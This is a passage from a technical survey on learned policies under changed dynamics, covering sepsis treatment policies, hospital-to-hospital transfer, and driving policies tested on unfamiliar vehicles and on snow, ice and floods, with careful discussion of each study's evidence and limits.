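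The lack of ventilators is a plausible explanation in Zambia, where breathing worsened in 36% of protocol patients and 22% of the others. It explains less in FEAST, where deaths from collapse of the circulation (4.6% with boluses, 2.6% without) accounted for about 2 of the 3.3 percentage points of excess mortality. Maitland and colleagues had expected to find that boluses killed children by flooding the lungs or swelling the brain. Deaths from respiratory failure were 2.2% with boluses and 1.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with no bolus, boluses were also more harmful in children who arrived with normal blood oxygen than in those who arrived with low blood oxygen.

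Other illnesses do not easily explain the FEAST result either. Of the children, 57% had malaria and 32% had severe anaemia, but the harm was consistent across children with and without these conditions. *Update on pediatric sepsis* lists several other possible explanations. A bolus may have switched off the body's own defence against shock or caused injury as blood flow returned, and either could happen in any hospital. The hospitals also lacked close monitoring, ventilation and drugs to support the circulation, which may have made a treatable complication fatal.

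The Zambian estimate is also imprecise, since it comes from one hospital and a moderate number of patients, and the clinicians knew which treatment each patient received. A before-and-after study in Uganda reported fewer deaths with early fluids, but a dedicated medical officer looked after the patients who received them, so either the fluids or the extra attention could have lowered the number of deaths.

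### Learned policies outside their own data

Some medical systems imitate clinicians, including the clones of insulin decisions and ECMO care described earlier and Invariant Causal Imitation Learning, a method tested on intensive-care records. Others, such as the AI Clinician and the vasopressin policy of Kalimouttou and colleagues, are designed to improve on clinicians' decisions. They also learn from records of those decisions, but they search for the actions with the highest estimated reward, so they often recommend something the clinicians did not do. A change of hospital can make their recommendations wrong, as it can with clones, because they rely on estimates of how each dose affected the original patients.

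In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommended doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. They trained it on records from a Boston hospital. In a second set of records from other US hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had happened to give doses close to its recommendations. This doesn't show that the recommendations would have saved the other patients, since unusually ill patients may both receive unusual doses and die more often.

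In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments that Komorowski and colleagues' system suggested for individual patients and questioned whether they were optimal. Komorowski's team responded that year with a more detailed account of their method. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, raise a broader objection to systems of this type, which divide time into fixed steps. Such systems can't distinguish one hour of treatment from four, and they give the same treatment to any two patients with the same recorded state, even if those patients respond differently.

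The vasopressin study, OVISS, is more recent and covers a narrower decision. Each hour after septic shock begins, its policy decides whether to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, using a reward that combined survival with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ function and norepinephrine dose. They then tested the policy on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

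The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and typically when the norepinephrine dose was lower. When a clinician's decision matched the policy's, the patient had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio means about 35% would. The result was consistent across the three outside databases, which is better evidence than a test in the hospitals that supplied the training data. But no clinician treated a patient on the policy's advice, and all the hospitals were in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about how the policy would perform in a ward without ventilators.

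The policy's recommendations also varied much less between databases than the clinicians' decisions did. Clinicians gave vasopressin to nearly half the patients in the Boston database, but to only 20% and 24% in the other two. The policy recommended it for 87% to 89% of patients in all three. This uniformity may be an improvement if the clinicians differed only by habit. But if they were responding to facts missing from the records, the policy would give the drug to many patients who had been denied it for good reason.

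Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *ABC'S of AI*. The OVISS records lacked the timing of antibiotics and whether clinicians had controlled the source of infection, which both affect treatment and survival. They put the study's E-value at 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it was associated with both receiving vasopressin and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.46 each. Kalimouttou and colleagues had run several checks for such factors, including adding features of each hospital to the analysis, but these can't supply the missing data. Combined trials of vasopressin and related drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so Murray and colleagues are cautious about the larger benefit in OVISS.

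They also criticise the reward. A death subtracts 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine adds 1, so 20 hourly reductions could cancel out a death if discounting is ignored. This matters because in FEAST and the Zambian trial, treatment improved short-term signs while more patients died. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, likewise said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

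Murray and colleagues also argue that two of the outside databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, can't reliably identify patients who meet the standard definition of septic shock. Their objection also applies to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), who compared fixed treatment strategies in MIMIC-IV and checked the findings in eICU in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*. If the patients selected from each database differ in kind, a policy can appear to transfer well or badly for reasons unrelated to how patients respond to treatment.

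### Borrowing from a larger hospital

A hospital with few records of its own can't estimate T accurately, and a larger hospital's records describe a different mix of patients. Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020), in *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, propose a way to combine them. The larger hospital shares its treatment policy and its estimated transition probabilities. The method assumes that both hospitals treat similar conditions and differ mainly in their proportions of various kinds of patient, which the records may not identify. It works as follows:

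1. Take a patient's history from the smaller hospital and infer the chance factors that could have led to the recorded outcome. In the model, each possible next state gets a score, equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the state with the highest score occurs. Knowing which state occurred narrows down the random numbers. The method sometimes uses the smaller hospital's probabilities to infer them and sometimes the larger hospital's, in a proportion that the researchers choose.
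2. Keep those random numbers, but replace the recorded treatment with the one the current policy would choose. The state that now has the highest score is the model's estimate of what would have happened to that patient.
3. Repeat this for many histories and estimate new transition probabilities from the results. Blend them with the smaller hospital's recorded probabilities, which keep most of the weight.
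4. Use the blended probabilities to improve the policy, while keeping it close to the larger hospital's policy. Then return to the first step with the new policy.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with the recorded treatment and an 80% chance with the alternative. In a model that keeps the random numbers, a patient who recovered would also have recovered with the alternative, because it made recovery more likely. A patient who did not recover would have had a 60% chance of recovering with the alternative. This gives the required 80% overall, since half the patients recover with either treatment and 60% of the other half recover only with the alternative.

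The last step chooses the policy π that minimises

λ KL(π‖ν) + (1 − λ) KL(π‖π_S),

where π_S is the larger hospital's policy, ν gives higher probability to actions with a higher estimated value, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With λ = 0, the smaller hospital simply adopts the other hospital's policy, and with λ = 1 it ignores that policy.

Killian and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator in which patients with diabetes are harder to treat because their glucose varies more after treatment. They hid the diabetes diagnosis from the learner. The larger hospital had 10,000 patient histories, 10% of them from patients with diabetes, and the smaller one had 2,000. In the main comparison, 80% of the smaller hospital's patients had diabetes. The reward was 1 for a discharge and −1 for a death, and they tested each policy on 5,000 new simulated patients.

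| Policy used in the smaller hospital | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from its own records only | −0.74 |
| Learned from both hospitals' records, pooled | −0.48 |
| Larger hospital's policy, unchanged | −0.39 |
| Clone of the smaller hospital's simulated clinicians | −0.21 |
| Full transfer method | −0.15 |
| Learned from its own records, with the diagnosis visible | −0.09 |
| Simulated clinicians, who knew the diagnosis | 0.15 |

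The full transfer method did best among the policies that lacked the diagnosis, but it was only slightly better than cloning the local clinicians. Giving the diagnosis to a policy learned from local records helped more than the transfer method did. For a hospital, recording the missing information may therefore be a better first step than using a more elaborate algorithm.

The method also gave no reliable advantage when the smaller hospital had only 500 histories, where the shortage of data was worst, and its advantage shrank when local data became plentiful. The test also favoured the method, since the simulator changed only the proportion of patients with diabetes and left out differences in staff or equipment.

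The experiment is also relevant to how much to trust OVISS, because both studies used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles the policy's. For the policy that the smaller hospital learned from its own records, the estimated reward was 0.64, while the true reward in the simulator was −0.74.

### A hidden response parameter for each patient

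Another approach is a hidden-parameter model, which assigns each patient one or a few numbers, θ, that stay the same during treatment and affect how the patient responds. The transition dynamics become T(s'|s,a,θ). Researchers fit one model to the records of many patients, then use a new patient's first few measurements only to estimate θ. Killian worked on such models with other colleagues before the transfer method, and they tested one on simulated HIV treatment in 2017.

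The insulin example from the previous section shows how this could work, again as simplified arithmetic and not dosing advice. Suppose glucose falls by θ mg/dL per unit of insulin, where θ is 40 in half of all patients and 80 in the other half. A new patient has a reading of 280 mg/dL and the target is 120. The expert's rule assumes that θ is 40, so it would give 4 units. In a patient whose θ is 80, that dose would be enough to lower glucose by 320 mg/dL, which would be disastrous.

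A cautious learner gives 1 unit first and sees the reading fall by 70 mg/dL. If meals and measurement error shift readings by about 20 mg/dL (one standard deviation), there is a 73% chance that the patient is a strong responder. The reading is now 210, so the expert's rule would give another 2.25 units, which would take a strong responder down to 30. A dose of about 1.1 units is safer because it would bring a strong responder to the target and leave an ordinary patient at about 165, with room for another dose.

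This depends on finding a first action that is safe for every plausible value of θ, and on an early response that reveals the danger. Glucose often meets both conditions, but fluid boluses in FEAST may not have met the second. Maitland and colleagues estimated that boluses roughly doubled the risk of death even among children whose shock had resolved within an hour, although the confidence interval (0.94 to 4.17) just includes no effect. A model based on how quickly each child's circulation recovered could have classed many of those children as patients who benefit from boluses.

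### Policies for one patient, similar patients or everyone

Wang and colleagues built *MedGym*, released in June 2026, partly to measure how much personalizing treatment could help. They fitted a separate sepsis simulator to each of 770 patients' intensive-care records. Each simulator combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network, and predicts six measurements of the patient's condition from the current state, the treatment and the time elapsed. They grouped patients together when each patient's simulator could predict the others' responses well.

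The researchers then trained three policies for each of 70 test patients. The first learned on the patient's own simulator, the second on a model of similar patients, and the third on a model of the whole population. Both models excluded the test patients. The researchers tested all three policies on the patient's own simulator, with treatment given either at fixed intervals or at times the policy chose. The main measure was the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and is higher when more organs are failing.

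| Policy trained on | Final SOFA score, fixed / chosen times | Patients with a lower score than under the population policy | Time with lactate in the safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 5.63 / 5.87 | 91% / 81% | 97% / 96% |
| Similar patients | 6.61 / 6.55 | 71% / 66% | 91% / 88% |
| The whole population | 7.34 / 7.28 | – | 89% / 89% |

On average, the more closely the training matched the patient, the better the final score. Training on similar patients improved the score a little under half as much as training on the patient's own simulator did. But it failed to improve the final score for about three patients in ten, and when policies chose their own treatment times, those trained on similar patients kept lactate in the safe range slightly less often than the population policy. Scores also varied widely between patients, and each policy came from a single training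 run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

The ranking was less consistent when policies had to learn from fixed recordings, as a hospital's usually would. Wang and colleagues tested several algorithms on ten patients. With DQN, training on similar patients was as good as training on the individual, and both were better than training on everyone. With Guarded CQL, training on similar patients hardly helped, and with standard CQL it was worse than training on everyone. The recordings came from a computer policy trained on each patient's simulator, so these results don't show how much a policy could learn from real clinicians' decisions.

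The individual policy gives an upper limit on performance but isn't a practical option. It was trained and tested on the same simulator, which was built from the patient's own record, and that record doesn't exist when treatment begins. The policy for similar patients also depends on that record, because Wang and colleagues used each test patient's fitted simulator to choose the patient's group. A hospital would have to choose the group from the first few measurements. Wang and colleagues leave inferring a patient's response from a short history to future work.

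## What happens when a driving policy is used on a different car or road?

Finding out how a patient responds to treatment takes time and carries some risk, but a car maker can weigh a car and test its brakes before selling it. Well-understood physics then predicts much of how the car will behave. Driving policies can still fail on unfamiliar vehicles because designers often train them on one car and never give them its measurements. Oh and Park (2026) point out in *MVAdapt* that an end-to-end policy, a single learned model that turns sensor readings into driving decisions, learns how its training car behaves without representing that behaviour explicitly.

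### What counts as dynamics in driving

A heavy vehicle needs more force than a light one to gain or lose speed. A vehicle's wheelbase (the distance between its front and rear axles) and steering range determine how sharply it can turn. Stronger brakes slow a vehicle more for the same pedal pressure, but only up to the limit of the tyres' grip, which is why friction determined the outcome in the earlier braking example.

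Delays matter too. At 20 m/s, a car whose brakes respond 0.3 seconds later than another's travels 6 m further before it starts to slow.

Other road users are also part of the transition dynamics, T, if the state includes them. A driver who edges into a gap relies on the car behind to slow down. In a city where drivers rarely give way, the same manoeuvre can cause a collision, even with the same car and road surface. People may also react differently to a bus than to a small car, so changing the vehicle can change how the traffic behaves.

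### The same steering angle in three vehicles

At low speed, when the tyres roll without slipping sideways, the middle of a vehicle's rear axle follows a circle of radius

R = L / tan δ,

where L is the wheelbase and δ is the angle of the front wheels. The table applies this formula to three vehicles. The shortest and longest wheelbases belong to a microcar and a bus that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation*, used in a simulator, and 2.8 m is typical of a mid-size car.

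| Vehicle | Wheelbase | Turning radius at 10° | Change of direction after 10 m | Angle needed for a 15.9 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcar | 1.52 m | 8.6 m | 66° | 5.5° |
| Mid-size car | 2.8 m | 15.9 m | 36° | 10° |
| Bus | 5.63 m | 31.9 m | 18° | 19.5° |

Suppose the expert drove the mid-size car and held the wheels at 10° through a bend. A clone that holds the same angle in the bus turns half as far as the expert and runs wide. In the microcar, it turns almost twice as far and cuts across the inside of the bend.

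At higher speeds the tyres do slip sideways, and the wheelbase alone no longer determines the turn. The sideways force on a tyre grows with its slip angle, which is the angle between where the wheel points and where it is actually going, but the force levels off when the slip angle is large. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the car's rotation rate ω changes according to

I · dω/dt = l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r,

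where F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, l_f and l_r are the distances from those axles to the centre of mass, and I measures how strongly the car resists being rotated. Two cars with the same wheelbase can therefore turn differently if one has softer tyres or carries its load further back.

### Separating the path from the controls

In a common design, the learned part of the system outputs a path instead of copying the expert's steering angles and pedal positions. The path is usually a series of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. A separate controller then works out the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it.

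Many systems use a PID controller, which measures the error between where the car is and where it should be, then corrects in proportion to that error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. If a loaded van falls behind the planned speed, the controller adds throttle and, as the error accumulates, keeps adding more until the van catches up. A controller made for the bus would also account for its wheelbase, steering at about 20° where the mid-size car needed 10°. The path can therefore stay the same while the controls change, so this design works across moderate differences between vehicles.

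A driving policy fails on a different car or road when no control input can follow its planned path. Suppose a policy trained on dry roads plans to take a bend with a 50 m radius at 15 m/s (54 km/h). This requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 4.5 m/s². The tyres can provide at most the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s². That is enough on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8 (7.8 m/s²), but not on an icy road with a coefficient of 0.2 (2.0 m/s²).

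The tightest curve the car can follow on the icy road at that speed has a radius of about 115 m. After 20 m, or 1.3 seconds, the car is about 2.2 m outside the planned path. The controller reacts to the growing error by steering harder, but the sideways force has levelled off, so a larger slip angle doesn't increase it. Braking doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses grip that the car needs for turning. The car had to enter the bend at no more than 9.9 m/s (36 km/h), and the learned part of the system sets the entry speed.

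A path can be impossible to follow on a dry road too. To drive in a circle with a 5 m radius, the microcar needs a steering angle of 17° and the bus needs 48°. If the bus's wheels turn no further than 40°, its tightest circle has a radius of 6.7 m.

Even when a large vehicle can follow the path, it may not fit in the lane. On a curve with a 15.9 m radius, the bus's front axle swings about 1 m outside the path of its rear axle, compared with 7 cm for the microcar. A path that keeps the microcar in its lane can put the front of the bus into the next lane.

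### How much a policy loses on unfamiliar vehicles

Oh and Park measured the loss in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that combines camera images with laser scans and outputs eight points for the car to follow. Its developers had trained it on one simulated saloon, a Lincoln MKZ.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

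TransFuser++ scored 80 in the MKZ. The same model averaged 19 across 27 vehicles from the simulator's catalogue and completed less than half of the route on average. It averaged 29 across another 31 vehicles, some with randomly altered physical properties.

TransFuser++ lost this much even though it outputs a path and leaves the steering to a PID controller. Oh and Park describe the controller as fixed and don't report tuning it for each vehicle, so part of the loss may have occurred because it suited only the MKZ. The loss would probably be smaller if a manufacturer tuned the controller for each car model.

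### Telling the policy which vehicle it is driving

MVAdapt, published in April 2026, keeps the part of TransFuser++ that interprets the scene but changes how the model plans the path. The model receives the vehicle's dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheel radius, gears, maximum engine speed and torque at different engine speeds. These inputs don't include tyre grip, brake strength or delays.

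A small neural network compresses these properties into a single set of numbers, which an attention mechanism uses to weight each part of the scene. Oh and Park suggest that this lets the model give more weight to clearance for a large vehicle, for example, and allow tighter manoeuvres for a short one. The last part of the model turns the result into eight points for the vehicle to follow.

MVAdapt is still an imitation learner. Its expert is CARLA's rule-based autopilot, which drove each of the 27 vehicles. The model learned to predict the autopilot's paths from about a million frames of accident-free driving. The method therefore needs demonstrations in many vehicles and a specification for each one.

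The researchers compared it with two methods adapted from robotics, URMA and BodyTransformer, which received the same properties and training data.

| Method | Average driving score, 27 training vehicles | Average driving score, 31 unseen vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, unchanged | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| URMA | 33.3 | 24.4 |
| BodyTransformer | 36.9 | 23.2 |
| MVAdapt | 78.2 | 63.0 |

On the training vehicles, MVAdapt scored nearly as well as TransFuser++ did in its own car. The controller was fixed, so better paths were enough to recover most of the lost performance.

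Giving a model the vehicle's properties doesn't guarantee an improvement. On unseen vehicles, both robotics methods did worse than the unchanged model, which didn't have this information. In a separate test, adding the properties directly to the model's input raised the score only from 25 to 32, while the full design reached 82. Oh and Park report averages without error bars, so it is hard to know how reliable the larger gain is.

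MVAdapt also made more mistakes on vehicles it hadn't trained on. It still completed about 97% of the route, but its average penalty multiplier fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the same multiplier it would get for hitting one fixed object per route.

The hardest case was a large delivery truck that the researchers had kept out of the training data. MVAdapt finished every route in it but scored only 30 because it committed many offences. The score rose to 62 after further training on about 37,000 frames of the truck being driven, which is about 3% as much data as the original training used. The remaining penalty was still about as severe as one collision with another vehicle per route.

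All of these results come from a simulator. Oh and Park leave tests on real vehicles and differences in steering response and delay to future work.

### Estimating the vehicle's properties while driving

DynaDreamer, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates a new vehicle's properties from the vehicle's recent motion, so it doesn't need a specification. This is much as a hidden-parameter model estimates a patient's response from the first few measurements.

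The system learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy by reinforcement learning on those predictions rather than by imitating an expert. The input is an overhead view with the car fixed at the centre. When the car turns by 0.1 radians (about 6°), an object 20 m away shifts by about 2 m in this view. How far the car turns for a given steering command depends on the vehicle, so a world model that lacks this information can't predict the next image well.

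DynaDreamer makes its predictions as follows:

1. A neural network takes the car's recent speeds, accelerations, rotation and control inputs. From these it estimates the mass, the resistance to rotation, the positions of the two axles, the stiffness of the front and rear tyres, and the maximum steering angle.
2. Equations of motion, including the one given earlier for rotation, use these estimates to predict the car's next movement. Further networks correct for effects that the equations omit, such as the levelling-off of tyre forces.
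3. The world model uses the resulting description of the car at every step of its prediction, and the system updates the description as the predicted car moves.

During training, the simulator supplies the true properties so that the network can learn to estimate them. Wang and colleagues trained the system in CARLA on 17 vehicles, from saloons to trucks, and randomly varied their mass, tyre friction, steering range and other properties. They then tested it on two vehicles from the earlier table: the microcar, which has a shorter wheelbase than any training vehicle, and the bus, which has a longer one.

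The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination, out of 100 drives per figure. STORM is the world model that DynaDreamer builds on. The middle row is a version of DynaDreamer that learns its own description of the car without the equations or the estimated properties.

| Method | Training vehicles, city / highway | Bus, city / highway | Microcar, city / highway |
|---|---|---|---|
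| STORM | 55 / 56 | 71 / 55 | 66 / 57 |
| DynaDreamer without physics | 60 / 92 | 92 / 97 | 61 / 86 |
| DynaDreamer | 69 / 93 | 90 / 95 | 87 / 82 |

Some description of the car helped in most conditions, but the physics made a clear difference only for the microcar in the city, where it raised the success rate from 61% to 87% and cut collisions from 35% of drives to 10%. The other differences between the bottom two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The bus results are also hard to interpret because no method had a collision in the bus, even those that performed badly in other vehicles.

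The system is far from ready for a road. Even in the vehicles it had trained on, it collided in 31% of city drives.

Its estimates of the new vehicles' properties were off by about 150% on average, but it still predicted their movements well, because different combinations of properties can produce the same motion. If a car's mass, its resistance to rotation and the stiffness of its tyres all double, it responds to gentle steering exactly as before, so steering data alone can't show whether they have doubled. An operator therefore shouldn't treat the estimates as measurements of the vehicle's weight or tyres.

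### Training on many vehicles without an expert

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that learns to drive by self-play. Copies of one policy control all the moving cars in a simulator and learn from the results of their own actions, without any demonstrations of how to drive.

At the start of each episode, every car receives a random length between 3.5 and 5.5 m and a random width between 1.5 and 2.5 m. It also receives four coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 that affect how it responds to throttle and steering commands and how it accelerates and moves. The policy receives these values as input, so it can learn to drive each car differently. Training covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres and took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors.

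The simulator also varies the traffic. Each car has its own reward, and the penalty for a collision can be large or close to zero, so the policy drives among both careful and reckless drivers. That may prepare it for places where people drive differently, but all of these drivers are versions of the same policy. When Xiong and colleagues compared its driving with recorded human traffic, its speed and acceleration were the least realistic aspects.

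The policy first learns from exact positions of cars and lanes, which a real car doesn't have. An image network then learns to reproduce the policy's choices from camera pictures. Training this network took 1.83 million pictures, each paired with a description of the scene, but didn't use the human driver's actions.

Xiong and colleagues tested the camera version on 88 simulated scenarios built from real street images. It scored 0.490 out of 1, compared with 0.452 for the best earlier system and 0.520 for the original policy, which was given exact positions. On the most extreme scenarios it scored 0.150, below the earlier system's 0.255. They changed how the benchmark measures comfort, route completion and time to collision, partly because their policy doesn't output a planned path, so small differences from earlier systems may not be meaningful.

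These scores measure driving in different street scenes, not in unfamiliar vehicles, so they don't show how much the random car properties helped. The properties also cover only passenger cars. The simulator models how cars move but not the forces on their tyres, so a policy can't learn from it what happens when a car slides on ice.

| Method | How the policy learns about the vehicle | What training needs | Tests on unfamiliar vehicles | Tests on a real car |
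|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAdapt | Receives its specification | Autopilot demonstrations in 27 simulated vehicles | 31 simulated vehicles | None |
| DynaDreamer | Estimates its properties from recent movement | Trial and error in 17 simulated vehicles with known properties | Simulated bus and microcar | None |
| TerraTransfer | Receives its size and response coefficients | Self-play, then images paired with scene descriptions | None reported | None reported |

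Some evidence comes from real vehicles, but for narrower tasks. Oh and Park cite *AnyCar to Anywhere*, which fine-tuned a general model of vehicle dynamics on real data so that it could follow a given path. They also cite *One Model to Drift Them All*, which adapted a single model to drifting in two different real cars. Both papers study vehicle control, and neither tests a complete policy for driving in traffic.

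### When only the appearance changes

*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) studies observation change instead, where the surroundings look unfamiliar but the car behaves as before. The policy has an encoder, which reduces each camera image to a short numerical summary, and a second part that chooses the controls from that summary. A classifier learns to predict whether a summary came from the old surroundings or the new ones, given the car's true state. The encoder learns to produce summaries that the classifier cannot tell apart.

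If the method succeeds completely, the policy receives the same summary in the same state in both settings and chooses the same actions. Liu and Cao prove that the policy then imitates the expert equally well in both. Their proof relies on the same actions leading to the same next states, so it doesn't hold if the new road is more slippery or the new car is heavier.

The researchers tested the method in a racing simulator based on CARLA, on tracks with the same shape but very different scenery, and kept the car's dynamics identical. With as few as 256 images from the new surroundings and no expert available there, the policy drove about as far without a collision as one trained with DAgger, which needs an expert's labels. They left differences in dynamics to future work.

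Snow changes both how the road looks and how well the tires grip it. If the state doesn't include friction, training a policy to treat a snowy road exactly like a dry one also teaches it to ignore a visible sign that it should slow down.

### Driverless cars on snow and ice

Most of the evidence from public roads comes from the companies that operate robotaxis, particularly Waymo. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo claims that its system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and says it is still working towards handling snowier weather.

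Before an ice storm in Atlanta in January 2026, Waymo said that it would adjust its operations as needed and that its cars had covered tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, according to AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). May Mobility, whose vans carried a standby operator, said it would suspend its service if necessary. Suspending service avoids the dynamics mismatch without solving it, so a winter without crashes doesn't necessarily mean that the policy can drive on ice.

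Waymo drove in several snowy cities that winter. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, reports that the company was adjusting how it charged its cars in the cold and where they picked up passengers when snowbanks were in the way. It was also learning how each city clears and closes its roads. These changes could make the service more reliable, but we can learn little from them about how the cars steer and brake when grip is low.

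Many of the cars also had a person at the wheel. Waymo had someone there during its tests in Denver (Fish, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026) and in the snow of California's Sierra Nevada (KUNR, *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026). Someone who can take over may prevent a slide from becoming a crash, so an uneventful test doesn't show what the policy would have done alone.

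Waymo told Fish that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet. This is plausible for recognising a snow-covered lane. But experience of how a car slides is harder to share between vehicles with different tyres, weights or brakes, unless the system accounts for those differences.

David Feil-Seifer, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, told KUNR that rain, snow and fog change sensor readings. A car's poor performance in snow may therefore come from errors in sensing the road rather than in estimating the tires' grip.

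In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would begin offering driverless rides in Denver (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*). In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that the coming winter around Detroit could be one of the industry's toughest tests, for both Waymo and Tesla. The two companies' systems differ in sensors as well as handling. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors.

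### Flooded roads and new vehicles

Flooded roads have already caused problems for self-driving cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in April after several drove into standing water, which the newspaper attributes to a software issue. In May the company suspended its US freeway service over safety concerns, particularly about flooded roads and construction zones. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports another case in November, when water was up to three feet deep in places.

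Neither report attributes the incidents to a dynamics mismatch. A car can drive into deep water because it doesn't detect the water or misjudges the depth, or because its policy has never learned how water affects a car. Only the last would be a failure to account for different dynamics, and a recall for a "software issue" could cover any of the three.

Waymo is also moving its driving system to new vehicles. Its sixth-generation system debuted in the Ojai, a van-like vehicle built by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, and the company plans to use Hyundai's Ioniq 5 too. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo began with about 100 Ojais and carried selected customers for free while it gathered feedback.

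Waymo's move from the Jaguar I-Pace to the Ojai is the closest real-world counterpart to the simulated tests of MVAdapt and DynaDreamer, but it can't show how well a policy transfers between vehicles, because Waymo changed the sensors and software too. The Ojai has 13 cameras, for example, while the Jaguar has 29. Waymo says the Ojai is only 1% larger than the Jaguar, a much smaller change than from a saloon to a delivery truck. A clearer test would run the same software in both vehicles on the same wet and dry roads, and compare their stopping distances and how closely they follow the planned path.

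## Can the learner reproduce the states the expert reached instead of its actions?

A controller that steers a bus along a path planned for a car follows the expert's positions but uses different steering angles. In other tasks, a learner can likewise copy the states in a demonstration and find its own actions for reaching them.

Suppose an expert lowers a patient's glucose from 280 mg/dL to 200, then 160, then 120, with insulin doses of 2, 1 and 1 units, so each unit lowers it by 40 mg/dL. If another patient's glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit, doses of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 units produce the same curve. This is simplified arithmetic, not dosing advice.

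A learner that aims for the curve doesn't need a record of the doses, so it can use demonstrations that lack actions or that come from an expert whose actions had different effects. According to *Learning from Observation*, the same action can have different effects even on two robots of the same make, because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. But the learner has to find its own actions, usually by trying them in its own setting or in a simulator of it.

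### What the learner matches

The learner can match either the states themselves or the changes between them. The state visit distribution, ρ(s), describes how often a policy visits each state. The equivalent for changes of state is

ρ(s,s') = ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a),

which is how often the policy is in state s and then moves to s'. Matching ρ(s) means that the learner's patients have a glucose level near 120 as often as the expert's did. Matching ρ(s,s') means that they also go from 200 to 160 as often.

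Pairs of successive states can contain information that single states lack. If the state is only a car's position, two cars that drive around the same block in opposite directions visit the same states equally often, but their pairs differ.

No one has a formula for the expert's distribution, so adversarial imitation relies on the classifier described earlier. Its output, c(x), is the estimated probability that a state or pair x came from the expert. With equal numbers of samples from the expert and the learner, the best possible classifier gives

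c(x) = ρ_E(x) / (ρ_E(x) + ρ_L(x)),

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the expert's and the learner's distributions. The learner's reward is then

log c(x) − log(1 − c(x)) = log(ρ_E(x) / ρ_L(x)).

Suppose 60% of the expert's glucose readings are between 110 and 130, compared with 20% of the learner's. The classifier gives readings in this range a 0.75 probability of coming from the expert, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If 5% of the expert's readings and 20% of the learner's are above 200, the reward there is about −1.4. The learner therefore gets a higher reward for moving patients from the high range to the middle one, without being told which range is healthy. The reward changes as the learner improves and is zero everywhere once the two distributions match.

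### When the expert's transitions are impossible

The reward is informative only if the expert's and the learner's samples overlap. Suppose the expert's patients went from a glucose of 200 to 120 in an hour, but the learner's patients can fall by at most 40 an hour. The learner can't produce the expert's pair, (200, 120), and its own best pair, (200, 160), never appears in the expert's data. A classifier can then label every pair correctly, and it gives the learner the same very low reward for lowering glucose to 160 as for letting it rise to 240.

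*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* illustrates this problem with a grid. The expert moves diagonally from the bottom left corner to the top right, while the learner can only move horizontally or vertically. The learner can't make any of the expert's moves, but it can pass through every square the expert visited, along with some neighbouring ones.

Matching single states is therefore less strict than matching pairs, and *Learning from Observation* describes it as the usual approach when the expert and learner have different dynamics. It can still fail badly. Gangwani and Peng trained simulated robots by matching single states, with and without a dynamics mismatch. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, doubling the density of its body cut the return from 5,974 to 923. For Hopper, which has one leg, tripling the friction in its joints cut the return from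 2,130 to 810.

### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

Gangwani and Peng's method, I2L, avoids impossible transitions by making the learner imitate a small collection of its own attempts. Over time, the collection comes to resemble the expert's demonstration. It works as follows:

1. The learner acts in its own setting and records its states and actions.
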